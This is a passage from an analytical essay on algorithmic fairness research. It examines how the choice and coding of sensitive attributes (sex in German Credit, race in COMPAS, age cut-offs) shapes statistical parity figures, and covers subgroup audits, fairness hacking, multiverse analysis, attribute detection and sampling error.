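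Some papers explain their choice, often by referring to the method under test. Badran, Côté and colleagues (2022), in *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?*, compared three ways of adjusting training data, using the German Credit, COMPAS and Adult datasets. They chose sex because some of the methods accept only attributes with two values, and sex was the only such sensitive attribute in their data. They also chose it because, by their account, it was the only sensitive attribute common to all three datasets.

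The second reason has some merit, because using one attribute throughout makes the datasets easier to compare. But all three datasets also contain age, so sex is not the only sensitive attribute they share if age counts as sensitive in each. Choosing sex also leaves out the racial disparity that ProPublica assembled the COMPAS data to investigate. An SPD for sex may be worth knowing in a study of reoffending, but needing a two-valued column is a poor reason to choose sex over race.

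Other researchers follow earlier papers. Quintanilla and Van Horebeek used the attributes that appear most often in the literature, relying on the survey by Le Quy and colleagues. In *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification*, Günlük and Lawless (2021) kept only African-American and Caucasian defendants in COMPAS, citing an earlier paper's method as their reason. Following precedent makes results easier to compare, but a choice made for convenience can then last for years without anyone defending it.

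Software defaults spread these choices further. By default, AIF360 splits age in the German Credit dataset into over 25, which it marks as privileged, and 25 or under. The documentation cites a 2009 paper by Kamiran and Calders as the source of the cut-off. A user can accept this default without considering whether lenders treat 26-year-olds more like 25-year-olds or 50-year-olds.

Quintanilla and Van Horebeek also chose a dataset in each field, such as finance or education, where an ordinary logistic regression model showed a large SPD against the protected group. This is sensible for testing a method that reduces SPD, but it means the starting values in their experiments are likely to be higher than those of a typical dataset.

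A researcher must also decide which group to call privileged. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) calculated the gap in base rates and called the group with the higher rate privileged. In the Adult dataset that group is men, as most people would expect. But under the same rule, a historically disadvantaged group would count as privileged if it had the higher base rate.

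Under this rule, the group with the higher base rate is always the privileged one, so the sign of the base-rate gap carries no information. Quintanilla and Van Horebeek instead define the protected group as the one that has historically faced discrimination, so the sign of their SPD can confirm or contradict the expectation that this group is worse off. With two groups, both approaches give an SPD of the same size.

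### A sex variable that the data cannot supply

Sex is missing from German Credit, one of the three datasets in which Badran and colleagues said they had used it. The dataset has a single column that combines sex with marital status, and the original documentation described its codes wrongly. The statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the errors in 2019, and the corrected data are available from the UCI Machine Learning Repository as *South German Credit* (2019). According to the repository, sex cannot be recovered because single men and non-single women share code 2. The code table also does not mention widowed women in any of the female categories.

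An analyst who reads code 2 as "female" therefore counts single men as women. Suppose a lender approves 80% of men and 60% of women, whatever their marital status. Suppose also that half the people with code 2 are single men and, for simplicity, that everyone with another code is a man. The approval rate for code 2 is then 70%, so the analyst finds a gap of 10 percentage points when the real gap is 20. If the lender also treated single and married people differently, the measured gap could be too large or too small. Nobody can correct the error afterwards, because the table does not show which people with code 2 are men.

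Simson and colleagues examined the use of German Credit in 22 papers, 10 of which reported extracting sex or gender from it. They point out that this mistake is visible only because those papers say which attribute they used. Most of the papers in their sample date from before or shortly after the correction, so many of the researchers could not have known about it.

Researchers no longer have that excuse, but some still use sex as a sensitive attribute in German Credit. Le Quy and colleagues list it in their survey, which other researchers use as a guide. AIF360's loader supplies a "sex" column by default, with men as the privileged group, and discards the combined column. Cornacchia and colleagues used gender in this dataset in 2023, and *APFEx* (2025), a paper on fairness for overlapping groups, lists sex among its sensitive attributes. SPD values for sex in German Credit should be disregarded,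 along with any ranking of methods that depends on them.

### How race becomes two groups

COMPAS has six values for race: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Simson and colleagues found 69 papers that used the dataset, and could reconstruct how the researchers had coded race in 59 of them. Those 59 papers used eight different group codings.

| Treatment of race in COMPAS | Papers |
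| --- | --- |
| Removed people in some groups | 38 |
| Merged some groups | 20 |
| Kept all six values | 1 |
| Could not be reconstructed | 10 |

Of the 59 papers, 53 used only two groups. The most common coding kept African-American and Caucasian defendants and deleted everyone else. Another compared African-American defendants with all other defendants as a single group. Only one paper, which used the full data, kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups.

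Le Quy and colleagues report 6,172 people in the cleaned dataset, and Quintanilla and Van Horebeek count 3,175 African-Americans and 2,103 Caucasians. By these counts, deleting the other groups removes 894 people, or about 14% of the dataset, whom merging would keep.

If not reoffending is the favourable label, the base rates are 47.7% for African-American and 60.9% for Caucasian defendants, a gap in the labels of −0.132. Le Quy and colleagues give the overall ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders, which implies that about 64% of the 894 other defendants did not reoffend. Merging them with the Caucasian defendants changes the gap only slightly, to about −0.141. But whether these defendants are left out or merged, nobody could discover that a classifier treats Hispanic or Native American defendants unusually badly.

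Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers reduce race to two groups partly because many methods are easier to use with two groups, and partly because benchmarking is simpler. This fits the reason Badran and colleagues give for choosing sex.

*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) covers 60 papers from the first three years of FAccT, 2018 to 2020, that discussed both fairness and race. Few described how they had chosen their racial categories, and fewer justified the choice. The categories often followed US law, but Abdu and colleagues argue that the habits of academic computer science had just as much influence. They distinguish several ideas of what makes someone a member of a racial group, including legal protection, social status, appearance and identity. Researchers used these ideas inconsistently, sometimes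 within one analysis.

How a dataset defines race affects who is in each group. Under the old American "one-drop rule", any Black ancestry made a person Black. Since 2000, the US census has let people report more than one race. Someone with a Black and a white parent could therefore count as Black in one dataset and as multiracial in another, and a researcher who kept only Black and white people would drop that person from the second dataset. Two statistical parity differences for "race" may compare different sets of people even when the group names match.

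Only one of the three researchers selected and coded the papers, and they do not claim that their findings apply beyond the sample. Still, the finding that few researchers explain their categories agrees with what Simson and colleagues saw in COMPAS.

Recent papers differ in whether they reduce race to two groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares Caucasian with African-American defendants in COMPAS, and *APFEx* reduces race to two groups in Adult. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) keeps all six racial groups in COMPAS and all five in Adult, so researchers can use more than two groups with either dataset. These three papers are too few to show how common either practice is now.

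### How merging and dropping change the figure

Suppose a lender's classifier makes the following decisions about three ethnic groups:

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| B | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| C | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Members of group C clearly do much worse than the others. Whether a report on the classifier reveals this depends on the group coding:

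| Group coding | Rates compared | Size of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three groups, highest minus lowest | 60% and 20% | 0.40 |
| C against A and B merged | 20% and 54% | 0.34 |
| A against B, with C dropped | 50% and 60% | 0.10 |
| A against B and C merged | 50% and 50% | 0 |

The predictions are identical in every row, but the last coding gives perfect parity. B and C together have 200 approvals among 400 people, the same as A, because the high rate in B offsets the low rate in C.

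A merged group's selection rate is the average of its parts' rates, weighted by their size, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. When the measure is the highest rate minus the lowest, merging groups can therefore reduce the difference but never increase it. The same is true of dropping a group. If an analyst instead names one group in advance and compares it with everyone else, merging can move the difference in either direction.

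The size of each group in a merged category also affects the result. If a group makes up 1% of the category, changing its selection rate from 100% to zero lowers the category's rate by only one percentage point. The rate for a merged "other" category therefore depends most on its largest group. When researchers compare African-American defendants in COMPAS with all other defendants, about 70% of those others are Caucasian.

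One good reason to merge small groups is that their rates can vary a lot by chance. Simson and colleagues accept that this problem has no easy solution. They recommend keeping the groups separate and reporting the uncertainty of each comparison, which at least lets readers tell a group with too little data from one that is doing well.

Many studies code the sensitive attribute as majority or minority, and FairGround does this by default when a user asks for binary data. This coding is easy to automate, but the majority is not always the privileged group. In COMPAS, African-American defendants make up just over half of the cleaned table, so anyone who assumed that the majority was privileged would get the direction of the disparity wrong. Simson and colleagues describe FairGround's defaults as starting points that users can change, and do not claim that they suit every dataset.

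Age also requires a cut-off, and the result can depend heavily on which one researchers choose. Suppose a bank's classifier gives the favourable outcome to 30 of 100 customers under 25, 80 of 800 customers aged 25 to 60, and 40 of 100 customers over 60. In the middle group, the rate is 10% at every age, and 400 members are aged 40 or under.

- Customers under 25 have a rate of 30%, against 13.3% for everyone older, so the SPD is +0.167.
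- Customers either under 25 or over 60 have a rate of 35%, against 10% for the rest, so the SPD is +0.25.
- Customers aged 40 or under have a rate of 14%, against 16% for those over 40, so the SPD is −0.02.

An analyst who split the customers at 40 would conclude that age made almost no difference. Researchers do use the middle coding. For example, *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) puts people under 25 and people over 60 in one group for the Bank Marketing dataset. This grouping captures a pattern in which the youngest and oldest customers both differ from those in between, but it would hide one in which the youngest did better than average and the oldest did worse.

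### Does the coding change which model looks fairest?

Differences in SPD would matter less if the same models ranked highest under every coding of the sensitive attribute. Simson and colleagues tested this on Bank Marketing, a dataset of a Portuguese bank's telephone calls to sell long-term deposits. The task is to predict whether a client subscribed. The dataset is among the most popular in fairness research, although this prediction does not obviously benefit the client.

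Nine papers in the sample used the dataset. They differed in which of two versions of the file they used and in whether the sensitive attribute was age, marital status or occupation. Those that chose age divided it into two groups in three different ways. Altogether, the nine papers used seven combinations of these choices.

For each of the seven, Simson and colleagues trained 13 models and averaged the results over ten random train-test splits. Twelve were the default configurations of AutoGluon, an automated machine learning library, and the other was a logistic regression. They ranked the models by predictive performance and by fairness, then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed from one combination to another. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

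The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of favourable predictions that are correct. The F1 rankings agreed fairly well across codings, with a mean correlation of 0.747. For the fairness measure they call equalised odds difference, the mean correlation was 0.04, so knowing which models were fairest under one coding barely helped predict which would be fairest under another. In one run, the second-best model under one coding was the second-worst under another.

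Simson and colleagues found some instability in rankings by parity difference, the highest selection rate minus the lowest, but less than with the other fairness measure. They explain that selection rates change less than true positive rates because a selection rate is calculated from everyone in the test set, while a true positive rate is calculated only from people with a favourable label.

The explanation depends on the formula in their appendix, which subtracts the lowest true positive rate from the highest and leaves out false positive rates. By the usual definitions, this is the equal opportunity difference. If their code follows the formula, the figure of 0.04 does not show how rankings by the full equalised odds difference would behave. False positive rates are calculated from people with an unfavourable label, who are far more numerous in this dataset, so those rates should vary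 less.

The proportions in the data support the explanation. Only about one client in nine subscribed. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* reports 20 times as many people aged 25 to 60 as outside that range, so fewer than 2,000 of the 41,188 clients are in the smaller group. If they subscribed at the average rate, a little over 200 of them would have a favourable label, and only a fraction of those would be in any one test set. A few different predictions could therefore change the ranking of the models.

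Parity rankings may also be more stable because the difference is always small when selection is rare, so a model that predicts few subscriptions does well however the sensitive attribute is coded. Ranking models by parity difference could then partly mean ranking them by how rarely they predict the favourable outcome, which has little to do with the groups. In that case, stable rankings would not mean that the measure had identified the fairest model.

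The F1 result is a useful check that the models did not change much between combinations, but it is not a fair benchmark for the stability of fairness measures because F1 does not use the groups. The seven combinations also differ in more than their groups. Some use a different version of the file, and because each model used only the non-sensitive columns, the choice of attribute also changed its inputs. Some of the disagreement between rankings therefore comes from differences in the data and some from chance, and the correlation of 0.04 is best read as the combined effect of all these choices. The combined effect is still the relevant one for a reader comparing two papers on "the Bank dataset", since the papers will differ in the same ways.

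Simson and colleagues ran a second experiment on the same seven combinations, using algorithms most of which were designed to be fair. They ranked the algorithms by accuracy and by the ratio of selection rates, and the fairness rankings were again unstable. So the greater stability they found for the parity difference may not extend to the ratio, although the two experiments used different models.

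In the much larger FairGround study, Simson and colleagues applied seven methods for improving fairness, plus an unmodified logistic regression, to all 136 combinations of dataset and attribute, with five random splits of each, producing 5,440 models. Some methods tended to do well, but their rankings varied considerably and none was consistently the best. In many cases a method changed a score by no more than 0.01 compared with the unmodified model.

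Because the datasets vary along with the attributes, the study does not isolate the effect of choosing one attribute over another, but it does suggest one way the choice could matter. Simson and colleagues used properties of the data to predict how much each method would change the equalised odds difference. For every method, one influential property was how easily the sensitive attribute could be predicted from the other columns. This can differ greatly between two attributes in the same table, so a method that works well for sex when sex is easy to predict may do little for an attribute that is hard to predict.

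Readers often cannot check which choices produced a published result. The 2024 paper by Simson and colleagues covers 280 experiments, 262 of which involved a prediction task. Of those, 23 did not give enough information to identify the sensitive attribute, and 41 did not give enough to identify the label. For half of the 262, readers would have to guess which columns the model used as inputs or could not tell at all. Source code would answer most of these questions, but it was available for only 108 of the 280 experiments.

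## Can a chosen set of groups hide a disparity, and how can the choice be checked?

A researcher can document every choice and still miss a large disparity by looking at one attribute at a time. Suppose 400 people apply for a loan, 100 in each combination of two sexes and two racial groups, and the lender's classifier has these selection rates:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
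| Women | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Men | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The SPD is zero for both sex and race. But among women the selection rate is 0.6 higher in racial group A than in group B, and among men it is 0.6 lower. Reporting the SPD for each attribute separately doesn't reveal the disparity, because it exists only in the combinations of sex and race. The zeros depend on the four combinations being the same size. If three-quarters of the women and half of the men were in group A, the SPD for sex would be 0.15, which might prompt a closer look.

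Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can happen unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making classifiers fairer often met their target for each attribute alone but left substantial disparities between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

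### Searching many subgroups at once

An auditor could compare every combination of attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes give 262,144 (2¹⁸) combinations, nearly six times the number of people in the cleaned Adult data. Most combinations would be empty, and many of the others would contain only one person.

Kearns and colleagues therefore weight each group's disparity by the group's size. For a group g, their measure is

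share of people in g × |selection rate of g − overall selection rate|

A classifier passes if every group the auditor considers scores no more than a chosen tolerance. Each of the four groups in the loan example scores 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. Weighting by group size keeps a classifier from failing because of chance differences in tiny groups, but it also makes those groups easy to ignore. If a lender approves half of all applicants but refuses everyone in a group that makes up 1% of them, that group scores only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

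To look for the worst group, the auditor trains a second model to predict the classifier's decisions from the sensitive attributes alone. If it predicts them better than guessing, selection rates must differ between some groups, and the rule it learned shows which ones. In the loan example, neither sex nor race alone predicts the decisions. But the rule "the lender approves women in group A and men in group B" correctly predicts the decision for 80% of applicants, and the group it picks out scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfair group and predicting the decisions are essentially the same problem. The auditor doesn't need the classifier's other inputs, which is useful when a company keeps them secret.

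The auditor still has to decide which rules the second model can learn. A linear model, which gives each attribute a weight and compares the total with a cut-off, can single out one of the four groups, but not women in group A and men in group B together. It would find a score of 0.075 and miss the 0.15. But an auditor who allowed any rule could define a group after the fact, such as everyone the lender refused, and call the classifier unfair to it. Kearns and colleagues make the same point about the set of people a classifier gets wrong. So the search removes the need to list groups by hand, but someone has to choose the attributes and the kinds of group that count.

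Kearns and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can always find an unfair group when one exists, even if the groups are defined by simple rules. Ordinary methods such as regression often work in practice, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that no such group exists.

An audit needs less data than the number of groups suggests. To estimate the score for every combination of d yes-or-no attributes to within an error of ε, an auditor needs data on a number of people proportional to d/ε². But this applies to the score weighted by group size. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, an error of 0.005 in the score is an error of 0.5 in the gap itself, so measuring a small group's gap accurately still requires data on many of its members. For audits of large language models, *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) suggests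 dividing the work among several auditors, who query the model separately and exchange summary statistics without revealing their queries.

Kearns and colleagues tested their method on 1,994 US communities, using 18 attributes mostly related to race, such as the racial composition of the population and the police force. The task was to predict which communities had high rates of violent crime. Always predicting a low rate gives about 30% error. Their models ranged from 21% error with no unfairness found to 12% error with a worst unfairness score of 0.025. The experiment shows that the search is feasible on real data, but the researchers equalised false positive rates instead of selection rates and measured the results on the training data.

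### Choosing after seeing the results

An analyst with many groups to choose from can also pick which ones to report after seeing the results. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) compares this to p-hacking, where researchers try different analyses until one is statistically significant. A company accused of discrimination would instead want an analysis in which the disparity disappears. To find one, the analyst can change either the attributes or the measure while keeping the other fixed.

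To show how easily the choice of attributes can change the result, Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and a classifier with no built-in bias. Some attributes still had large gaps by chance. If such a classifier selects half the people, and each attribute splits them roughly in half, about 50 of the 1,000 attributes will have an SPD above 0.2 in absolute value. Someone who wanted to accuse the classifier of bias could report one of those, while its owner could report one of the many with a gap near zero.

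They then trained a model on a US health survey to predict how much people use medical care, and compared groups on 134 yes-or-no attributes. For race, they calculated the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of gaps compatible with the data, both for a single test and after a Bonferroni correction. The correction divides the accepted 5% error rate by 134, the number of tests, which widens the intervals.

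| Measure, in percentage points | Gap for race | Interval for one test | Interval after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPD | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Difference in error rates | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |

The text of the paper says that the difference in error rates remains significant after correction, but by these figures only the SPD does.

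Meding and Hagendorff recommend such corrections as a protection against hacking. The corrections make it less likely that a classifier is wrongly judged unfair, but they can also help someone hide a real disparity. An analyst who tests race alone finds a significant equal opportunity difference. If the analyst adds 133 attributes that nobody asked about, the correction widens the interval to include zero, and the difference is no longer significant. A fairer rule would be to correct only for attributes that someone had a reason to test, and to treat the rest as exploration. There would normally be a reason to test race in any US study of health care.

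Changing the measure gives an analyst even more freedom. On the same survey, eight of 12 measures indicated bias against Black people and four indicated bias against white people. This count appears to include gaps too small to distinguish from chance, since every measure was counted as showing bias against one group or the other. In a simulation, SPD and two other measures showed no bias even though the classifier's accuracy differed by 70 percentage points between two groups.

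This shows that hacking is possible, but not that anyone does it. Meding and Hagendorff call the COMPAS dispute arguably the most famous case, but say they cannot claim either side did it on purpose. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely to have a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both measures are reasonable, and they usually conflict when reoffending rates differ between the groups. The inconsistent group codings in papers that use COMPAS or Bank Marketing are not evidence of intent either, because habit and convenience explain them just as well.

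### Rerunning the evaluation under many choices

A multiverse analysis addresses selective reporting by repeating an analysis under every combination of the decisions an analyst could plausibly have made. The method comes from psychology. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied it to predicting which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance, with race as the sensitive attribute. They combined nine design decisions, such as the type of model and whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, to produce 61,440 models. They then evaluated every model in 28 ways:

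- They either kept the racial groups separate or compared the majority with everyone else.
- They either kept or left out, at the evaluation stage, the groups already dropped from training.
- They used the full test set or one of six parts of it, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens.

They measured the equalised odds difference, on Fairlearn's scale from 0 to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest values across the 28 evaluations differed by at least 0.9. Two models they examined closely had values of 1.000 and 0.638 when evaluated on the full test set with all groups separate. Both could get a perfect 0 under another evaluation, without any change to their predictions. Merging the minority groups often hid differences in how the model treated them.

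The 94.51% figure is probably due in large part to very small groups. The smallest racial group was 0.01% of the data, and the two smallest together were 0.33%. In a test set for one city, such a group might have only one or two members with a favourable label, so its true positive rate could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The largest gap in true positive rate between any two groups will then often be near 1, whatever the model. SPD has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

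Some of the 28 evaluations are less defensible than others. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving out racial groups, but included that option because people do it. The spread therefore shows how far a determined evaluator could shift the result, rather than how much careful evaluators would disagree.

Even so, publishing the results of all the evaluations would make it much harder to mislead readers by choosing one. Running them all takes little compute, since they can use the same stored predictions. Varying the design of the model takes more because it requires retraining, but a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most influential decisions. The top one, which many papers would leave out, was how Simson and colleagues balanced the split between training and test data. It accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the fairness measure.

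### Fixing the choice in advance and reporting more of it

Another way to prevent selective reporting is to name the attributes before seeing any results. Meding and Hagendorff suggest registering them with a journal, along with the measure and the reasons for choosing it. In *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations*, Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues (2020) similarly propose that, before building a model, a company identify the protected attributes in its data, check which other columns correlate with them, and then choose a fairness criterion.

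Registering the groups in advance works best with new data. The standard benchmarks are public, and surveys describe how their labels differ between groups, so a researcher who registers "sex in Adult" already has a good idea of the result. Registering a poor choice also doesn't improve it. For the correlation check, Morse and colleagues advise caution with any column that has a correlation above about 0.5 with a protected attribute. They also list combinations of weaker columns that together reveal the attribute as a source of unfairness, but a table of pairwise correlations wouldn't show these.

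Reporting every available attribute would stop researchers from leaving out an inconvenient one, but it would also produce more chance findings and put privacy at risk. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (2022) describes how a developer who is not allowed to see the sensitive attribute can work it out from the statistical parity difference (SPD). Suppose a test set has 100 women and 200 men, and an auditor tells the developer the SPD, women minus men, of any model. The developer submits two models that make the same predictions, except that the second approves one extra person. A rise of 0.01 in the SPD means that person is a woman, and a fall of 0.005 means a man. With enough queries, the developer can learn the sex of everyone in the test set.

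Documenting the group coding lets others see and change a bad choice, though it doesn't prevent one. The most useful documentation would be the number of people and the number selected for each original value of the attribute. For race in COMPAS, that is only six pairs of numbers, from which a reader could calculate the SPD after merging or dropping any groups. Very small groups would need some protection, since the counts could reveal what happened to individuals.

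Researchers can also evaluate every attribute on every task, as *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does with gender, age and race on five prediction problems in eight US states. This prevents them from pairing each dataset with whichever attribute suits their method. But someone still chose the three attributes, and the paper mostly gives averages over all 120 combinations. An average can look good even if the method fails for one attribute, so the results for each attribute should appear next to it.

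### Can software find the sensitive columns?

In *A statistical approach to detect sensitive features in a group fairness setting*, Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023) consider the usual choice of sensitive attributes too subjective and propose to automate it. Their method measures the statistical dependence between each column and the label, and marks a candidate column as sensitive if its dependence is at least the median across all columns. They find that several attributes usually considered sensitive do not necessarily lead to disparities, and conclude that there is no need to prohibit their use.

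This changes what "sensitive" means. People normally call race sensitive because unequal treatment by race would be wrong, whether or not it occurs in a particular table. If an attribute has to produce a disparity to count as sensitive, an audit can never report that a classifier treats the races equally, because race would have dropped off the list. The median is also an arbitrary cut-off, since about half the columns are above it in any table, however strong or weak the dependence is. A person still has to pick the candidates. Pelegrina and colleagues note that in COMPAS the seriousness of the charge divides defendants into groups, but that people do not treat it as sensitive. The method is better suited to suggesting where to look for disparities before training a model.

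Language models can use the meaning of a column as well as its statistics. Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, tested this on 66 tables with 2,061 hand-labelled columns. A language model first identifies the type of each column from its name and five values. It then uses sample rows from the whole table to classify the column as sensitive or not in that context. One open model, Qwen3 14B, found 94% of the sensitive columns (its recall), and 73% of the columns it flagged were sensitive (its precision). Google's commercial tool, which relies on patterns such as the format of an email address, had a recall of 63% and a precision of 53%.

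Most of the language models wrongly classified generic identification numbers as not sensitive, and they often flagged names that the human labellers had not considered sensitive in context. These were fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. A more basic limitation is that "sensitive" here means able to identify a person. An email address is highly sensitive in that sense but defines no group to compare, while sex identifies hardly anyone by itself. The results are therefore good evidence that language models can recognise what a column contains, but weak evidence that they can choose attributes for a fairness audit.

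Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer to that task in *FairAgent*. Their system uses a language model to recommend the sensitive attributes and the label for a dataset, and the user can override both. But they tested it only on Adult and a dataset of law students, two benchmarks whose usual sensitive attributes appear in many papers that a language model could have seen in training. They report the accuracy and fairness of the resulting classifiers, but not how often the system recommended the right attributes. In describing the experiments, they don't name the attribute used to compute the parity figures.

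Language models can also help write up an audit without choosing anything. In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026), ordinary software calculates the fairness figures and a language model turns them into a report. For a table of 395 students, this took 5,673 tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with 15,150 when the model analysed the data directly. This approach also avoids giving personal records to the language model.

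### Cut-offs and missing attributes

An algorithm can also choose the cut-offs that divide a numerical column, but the existing work solves a different problem from the one that arises with SPD. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2026) divides a column such as income into bins that each have the same mix of demographic groups. In its example, 16 people, half red and half blue, are ordered by income. Four bins of four people would put three reds and one blue in the lowest bin, whereas bins of six, two, four and four people are each half red and half blue.

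The algorithm takes the groups as input, so it can't be used to choose whether "young" should end at 25 or 40 when age is the sensitive attribute. A perfectly balanced division may not exist, in which case the user has to accept some imbalance. Asudeh and colleagues state that balanced bins do not guarantee a fair classifier. For age, a plot of the selection rate at each age would be more informative than any automatic cut-off.

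Sometimes the sensitive attribute is missing from the data, often because a company isn't allowed to collect it or chooses not to. An analyst can then estimate the SPD from other columns. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple method in which a second classifier guesses each person's group and the analyst treats the guesses as correct. This method tends to exaggerate disparities. Suppose 80% of the applicants from a city's north side belong to group A and 20% to group B, with the proportions reversed on the south side. Each side has 100 applicants, and the lender approves 60% of those in the north and 40% in the south, regardless of group. The true selection rates are 56% for group A and 44% for group B, an SPD of 0.12. If the analyst counts everyone in the north as group A and everyone in the south as group B,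 the estimate is 0.20.

A weighted estimate fixes this by counting each northern applicant as 0.8 of a member of group A and 0.2 of a member of group B, which gives exactly 0.12. But it can show the wrong group as favoured if the lender treats the groups differently within each area. Suppose the lender approves 55% of group A and 80% of group B in the north, and 20% of group A and 45% of group B in the south. The overall rates for the two areas are still 60% and 40%, so the weighted estimate remains 0.12 in favour of group A, although the true SPD is 0.04 in favour of group B.

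A company auditing its own classifier can avoid this error by estimating group membership from all of the classifier's inputs, because two people with identical inputs get the same decision. An outsider who has only addresses can't do this. Fabris and colleagues study the company's situation, using methods that estimate each group's share of the accepted and of the refused without having to classify individuals well. If women are an estimated 35% of 400 accepted applicants and 60% of 600 refused ones, then 140 of 500 women and 260 of 500 men were accepted, and the SPD is −0.24. If the true share among the accepted is 40%, the SPD is −0.19, so modest errors in the shares matter.

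These methods gave better estimates than earlier ones in all five sets of experiments, which included changes in the population between training and use. They could also estimate disparity well even when they were poor at guessing an individual's group, which reduces the risk of misuse. Fabris and colleagues still prefer attributes that people report themselves, because guessing someone's race or sex can be harmful and reinforce stereotypes. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) adds that predicting sensitive attributes could be unlawful in some countries.

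Cornacchia and colleagues test for bias by changing a refused applicant's details, such as income and length of employment, until the loan classifier approves the application. They then check whether a second classifier's guess about the applicant's sex has changed. They treat it as a sign of bias if a woman's profile has to look like a man's to be approved. This test is useful for detecting stand-ins for sex, but the guess could also change because the loan classifier relies on a relevant fact, such as income, that differs between men and women.

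### Who should choose the groups?

The best reason to leave the choice to people is that data can't show which differences in treatment would be wrong. Race and the seriousness of a charge may both predict a court's decision, but only a legal or moral judgement explains why a disparity by race is a concern and a disparity by seriousness usually isn't. Detectors also work only on the columns in a dataset. The usual benchmarks have no column for religion, so even a perfect detector would miss it, as researchers have.

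People have often chosen sensitive attributes badly. Researchers have picked sex because their method needed two groups, and have analysed a sex column in German Credit that does not record sex. A language model given the corrected documentation might well have caught that mistake. These failures are a reason not to leave the choice to whoever runs the experiment, but they don't justify giving it to an automated detector. The list of attributes could come from anti-discrimination law or from the people affected by the decisions. Meding and Hagendorff suggest involving those people as one way to decide what takes priority. Software could then match columns to the list, report which attributes are missing, calculate SPD under every reasonable coding and search combinations of attributes for disparities.

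There is some evidence that such a division of labour would work. When Telkamp and Hulsebos asked five language models to find sensitive tables among 23 humanitarian datasets, the models flagged far too many. Giving the models the written rules that aid organisations use for sharing data improved precision for four of them, from 47% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini. The test was small, and its rules were meant to protect people in crises rather than prevent discrimination, but the models did better when people had first specified what counted as sensitive.

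## How precise is the figure on a test set?

Even when everyone agrees on the groups, a classifier's measured SPD depends on which people are in the test set. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 200 people, a fifth of a dataset the size of German Credit, with 60 from one group and 140 from the other. In the wider population, the classifier selects 70% of each group, so the true SPD is zero. In the test set, it might still select 39 of the 60 and 101 of the 140, which gives an SPD of 0.650 − 0.721 = −0.071.

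### The standard error

The standard error (SE) measures how far a figure typically strays from its true value through the luck of the sample. For two independent groups with selection rates p₁ and p₂ and n₁ and n₂ test cases,

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

In the example, the standard error is √(0.21/60 + 0.21/140) = √0.005, or about 0.07. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here about ±0.14. If the developer repeated the test on many fresh samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true SPD. The result of −0.071 is therefore compatible with both perfect parity and a gap of 20 percentage points.

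Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Adding 1,000 test cases from the larger group would narrow the interval only to ±0.12. If both groups grew in proportion, an interval of ±0.05 would take about 1,500 people. The interval is much narrower for the Adult data. With a fifth of the cleaned table as the test set, the invented classifier's SPD of −0.174 has an interval of about ±0.014.

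The formula assumes that the test cases are independent, which is not always true. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used hospital data with 19,938 stays by 13,998 patients. They calculated their intervals by resampling patients instead of stays, because two stays by one patient provide less information than one stay each by two patients.

### Gaps that appear by chance

Chance raises a signed SPD as often as it lowers it, so the errors cancel over many test sets. Absolute values can't cancel because they are never negative. A developer who reports them should expect an average gap of about 0.8 times the standard error, or 0.06 in the example, even from a classifier with perfect parity.

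The problem grows with the number of groups, because the gap is the largest selection rate minus the smallest, and with more groups, chance is more likely to make one rate unusually high or low. The table gives the approximate average gap when a classifier selects 70% of every group in the population, so the true gap is zero.

| Number of groups | 200 people in total | 100 people in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
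| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

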